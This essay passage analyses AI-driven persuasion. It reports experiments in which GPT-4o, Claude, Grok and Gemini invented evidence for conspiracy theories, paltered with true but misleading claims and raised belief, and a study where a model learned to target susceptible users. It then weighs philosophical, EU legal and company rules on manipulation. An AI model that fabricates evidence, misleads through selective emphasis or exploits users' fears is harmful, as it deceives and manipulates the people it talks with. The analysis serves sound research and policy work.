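*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) extends earlier work on GPT-4o promoting conspiracy theories to four experiments with 3,996 Americans. The researchers again randomly assigned the model to argue for or against a theory that the participant was unsure about. They chose undecided people because committed believers and skeptics differ in many ways, which would have made the effects of arguing for and against a theory hard to compare.

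One participant was 49% sure that the government spreads chemtrails to control behavior. GPT-4o invented evidence for the theory and answered the participant's remarks until their confidence reached 99%. Their confidence fell to 10% after a second conversation corrected the false claims.

The averages were less dramatic. A version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for a theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against one. The ordinary version raised belief by 11.9 points and lowered it by 12.9. Neither pair of effects differed significantly in size. In both experiments, people rated the model's arguments as stronger and less adversarial when it was promoting the theory. (A pooled analysis in the same paper reports better ratings for the model that argued against the theory, which contradicts the paper's abstract, so one of the two is probably a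 mistake.)

The fourth experiment used newer models with their normal safeguards and a prompt that allowed them to invent evidence. The table shows the results when they were prompted to argue for the theory.

| Model | Conversations in which it tried to | Share of its claims that were false | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
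| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory instead. The other three models could also lower belief by 17 to 25 points when instructed to.

These conversations were like those used to talk believers out of a theory, and the model could dispute any doubt a participant raised. A reply that invents evidence against a stated doubt is a responsive counterargument as defined here, and it is also a clear case of manipulation on the trickery account. Removing trait-based targeting would not prevent it, because the model needs to know only what the person has just said.

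Arguing against a theory was more likely to change someone's belief drastically than arguing for it. In the first experiment, 16% of participants who heard arguments against the theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote a mock social media post about the theory and said whether they would share it. After a model argued against the theory, the share who would post in its favor fell by 23.9 percentage points. None of the models significantly raised that share by arguing for the theory. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately believe, although none of these posts were published.

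### When targeting a trait is welcome

El-Sayed and colleagues see "little inherent process harm in personalisation" and think that fitting rational arguments to the listener can even be a duty. Their example is offering someone with a history of burnout reasons to take a break from work. A health adviser who picks those reasons because of the person's medical history, to persuade them, is using trait-based targeting as defined here. But that history also makes the reasons good, and few patients would object to learning how the adviser chose the reasons. People also sign up to be persuaded, for example by programs for losing weight or learning a skill.

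The same knowledge can help a manipulator. El-Sayed and colleagues note that fearmongering may work better on someone prone to anxiety. They also describe a fitness coach who cites scientific evidence about exercise while shaming the client about their body. One message can contain both rational persuasion and manipulation, and they concede that the distinction is hard to sustain in practice.

Susser and colleagues would ask whether the influence is hidden. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that it is unclear what a persuader has to reveal, such as whether a government that prints graphic warnings on cigarette packs must also explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and colleagues reply that it need not, because people can guess roughly why the warnings are there. The warnings would be manipulative if the alcohol lobby had secretly paid for them to move people from smoking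 to drinking. A user of an app for quitting smoking similarly expects it to adapt to them. Someone who asks a general chatbot about the attacks of 11 September probably does not expect it to estimate how frightened they are and choose its arguments to suit.

### Adding a truth condition

A defender of the original line could require responsive replies to be true. Costello and colleagues tested something similar in their third experiment by instructing ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. When the model argued for a theory, 5.9% of its claims were false, compared with 22.8% without the instruction, and it raised belief by 4.6 points instead of 11.9. The instruction hardly changed the effect of arguing against a theory, which still lowered belief by 11 points.

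Part of the improvement came from the model changing sides. In 14.8% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote the theory, it did not, and belief fell by an average of 14.4 points. In the rest, it made mostly true claims and still had 64% of the ordinary version's effect. The researchers call this paltering, or using true statements to mislead. A model can emphasize suspicious details, leave out their ordinary explanations and let the person draw the wrong conclusion.

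In the jet-fuel example, a model could truthfully state that jet fuel burns well below the melting point of steel and that the towers were designed with an aircraft impact in mind. These claims would still mislead if the model left out how much strength steel loses in a fire.

The truth condition therefore has to apply to the whole argument. One way to test an argument is to tell the person what the system got wrong or left out, and see whether their new belief survives. The corrective conversations in these experiments were a partial test, since they addressed false claims but not omissions. In the first experiment, correction lowered belief by 19.2 points among people whom the model had persuaded of a theory, leaving them 5.8 points below where they had started. In the fourth, the model had argued against a theory, and correction left the effect of that argument in place. This difference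 between informing people and misleading them is promising. But the correction was itself a persuasive conversation, and in the first experiment it probably did more than cancel the earlier one, since people ended below their starting point.

Even a strict requirement that claims be true doesn't explain what is wrong with the soothing reply, because its claims about independent engineers and about people who feel relieved may all be accurate.

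### Treating targeting as a risk

A defender could instead drop the claim that targeting is wrong in itself and treat it as a risk factor. This fits the views of Susser et al. and El-Sayed et al. The philosopher Sophie Gibert goes further and argues that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right.

On this view, the case for suppressing targeting depends on how much harm it does and what people would lose without it. The evidence doesn't support treating all traits alike. Giving models people's age, party and education made political conversations only slightly more persuasive. Costello and colleagues found that age, race, religiosity and politics didn't reliably predict how much a model could persuade someone, although people who trusted AI were persuaded more. Targeting financial trouble and distress deserves more concern, because most of the models that Jiang and colleagues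 tested exploited them. Restricting that exploitation would still allow models to give advice about burnout.

Susser and colleagues require that the manipulator intend the influence to be hidden. But in the experiments by Williams and colleagues, a model trained on users' ratings learned to pick out susceptible users, though nobody had told it to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several responses. One drops the requirement of intent. Another, from Michael Klenk, defines manipulation as influencing someone without caring whether the method shows them any reasons. That description suits a system whose training rewards whatever works. A third blames designers who did not take enough care to prevent the manipulation.

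### European law

*Article 5* of the EU's AI Act prohibits some AI practices. *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, says that the bans took effect on 2 February 2025 and that authorities must assess each case separately. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026 to simplify its implementation.

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act bans systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique has the aim or effect of seriously impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* adds that the ban applies even when nobody intended to manipulate, so a developer cannot avoid it by arguing that the system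 learned the technique in training.

Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also requires a serious distortion of behavior and significant harm. The list does not include fear and distrust of the government. Poverty can qualify, but an airline customer who followed the assistant's advice to take the voucher would have lost only $270, which may not count as significant harm.

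The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) are not binding, but they explain how the Commission reads these bans. They allow persuasion that appeals to emotion as well as reason, as long as it is open about its aims, gives accurate information and leaves people free to decide. These conditions are closer to the philosophers' concern with openness and truth than to a rule about traits.

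Regulation (EU) 2024/900, most of which has applied since October 2025, governs political advertising and restricts the personal data that advertisers may use to target people online. An advertiser may use personal data only if it collected the data from the people it targets and they explicitly consented to its use for political advertising. Even with consent, it may not profile people using especially sensitive data, such as their political opinions, religion or health.

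It is unclear how these rules apply to a campaign's chatbot. Someone who explains why they distrust the official account of the attacks may reveal a political opinion, and the model has to process those words to answer them. A broad reading of the rules could restrict both the answer about steel and the soothing reply. A narrow reading that covers only the choice of who sees an advertisement might restrict neither.

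### Company rules

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. Versions published in 2025 told models not to help anyone manipulate the political views of specific people or demographic groups. A model could write persuasive political content for a broad audience, or for an individual as long as it did not exploit that person's psychology or circumstances. The spec also ruled out steering users toward an agenda by concealing relevant facts or emphasizing them selectively, which covers paltering.

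OpenAI's usage policies, which bind its customers, depend more on what the models are used for. The October 2025 version forbade deceiving people or exploiting their vulnerabilities, and it also forbade all political campaigning and lobbying. A campaign therefore could not use the models to argue with voters, even with honest arguments.

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes the character and conduct the company wants in its Claude models. It allows Claude to change people's beliefs with evidence, argument and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant, but not with techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. Claude also should not mislead people through technically true statements or selective emphasis. The constitution treats it as a warning sign if Claude is reluctant to disclose how it is influencing someone, which is similar to the test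 Susser and colleagues use.

The table applies each rule to the jet-fuel example. In the last column, the person doubts that there was a government plot, and the model responds with invented evidence that there was one.

| Rule | Turns mainly on | Figures for steel | Soothing reply | Invented evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, 5(1)(a) | Technique and harm | Allowed | Allowed unless significant harm is likely | Allowed unless significant harm is likely |
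| AI Act, 5(1)(b) | Type of vulnerability and harm | Allowed | Probably allowed | Allowed if it exploits no listed vulnerability |
| Regulation 2024/900, targeting rules | Data, in political advertising | Unclear in a campaign's chatbot, otherwise not covered | The same, with a stronger case for a ban if it uses a political profile | Truth makes no difference |
| OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) | Technique and political aim | Allowed | Forbidden if it exploits the fear to change political views | Forbidden |
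| OpenAI's usage policies (October 2025) | Purpose and technique | Allowed outside campaigns | Forbidden in campaigns or if it exploits the fear | Forbidden |
| Anthropic's constitution | Technique and honesty | Allowed | Forbidden if it exploits the fear | Forbidden |

The AI Act is the most permissive toward the soothing reply because giving up a false belief about the attacks is unlikely to hurt anyone. It could be less permissive if the system used the same fear to persuade the person to stop taking medicine or hand over their savings.

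A company's models may not follow its written rules. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 the month after it published the constitution, but the model promoted conspiracy theories in almost every conversation where the researchers told it to. The constitution makes an exception for statements that both sides understand are not the model's own view, such as a persuasive essay a user has requested, but the participants had not asked the model to mislead them.

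### What rules about data miss

A campaign could meet every condition on personal data and still lie. Suppose a voter consents to a conversation and objects that a candidate's tax plan would raise heating bills, and the chatbot cites an invented study to claim that bills would fall. The chatbot used no profile, so tighter limits on personal data would not have stopped it. The most persuasive models in the large political experiments also tended to be less accurate, so a rule that blocked profiles but rewarded persuasion could leave the larger problem of false claims in place.

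Data rules are also hard to apply to traits that a model infers during a single chat. An operator can show a regulator that it bought no data, stored no profile and put nothing about the voter in the prompt, even if the model used estimates of the voter's traits in its replies and left no record of them. The law may well treat these estimates as personal data, but the voter cannot ask to see or delete them if no record exists.

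A regulator could find either problem only by examining what the system writes. The counterfactual test can reveal the targeting, but not a lie that the system tells everyone who gives the same reason. To find that lie, the regulator would have to check both the system's claims and what it left out.
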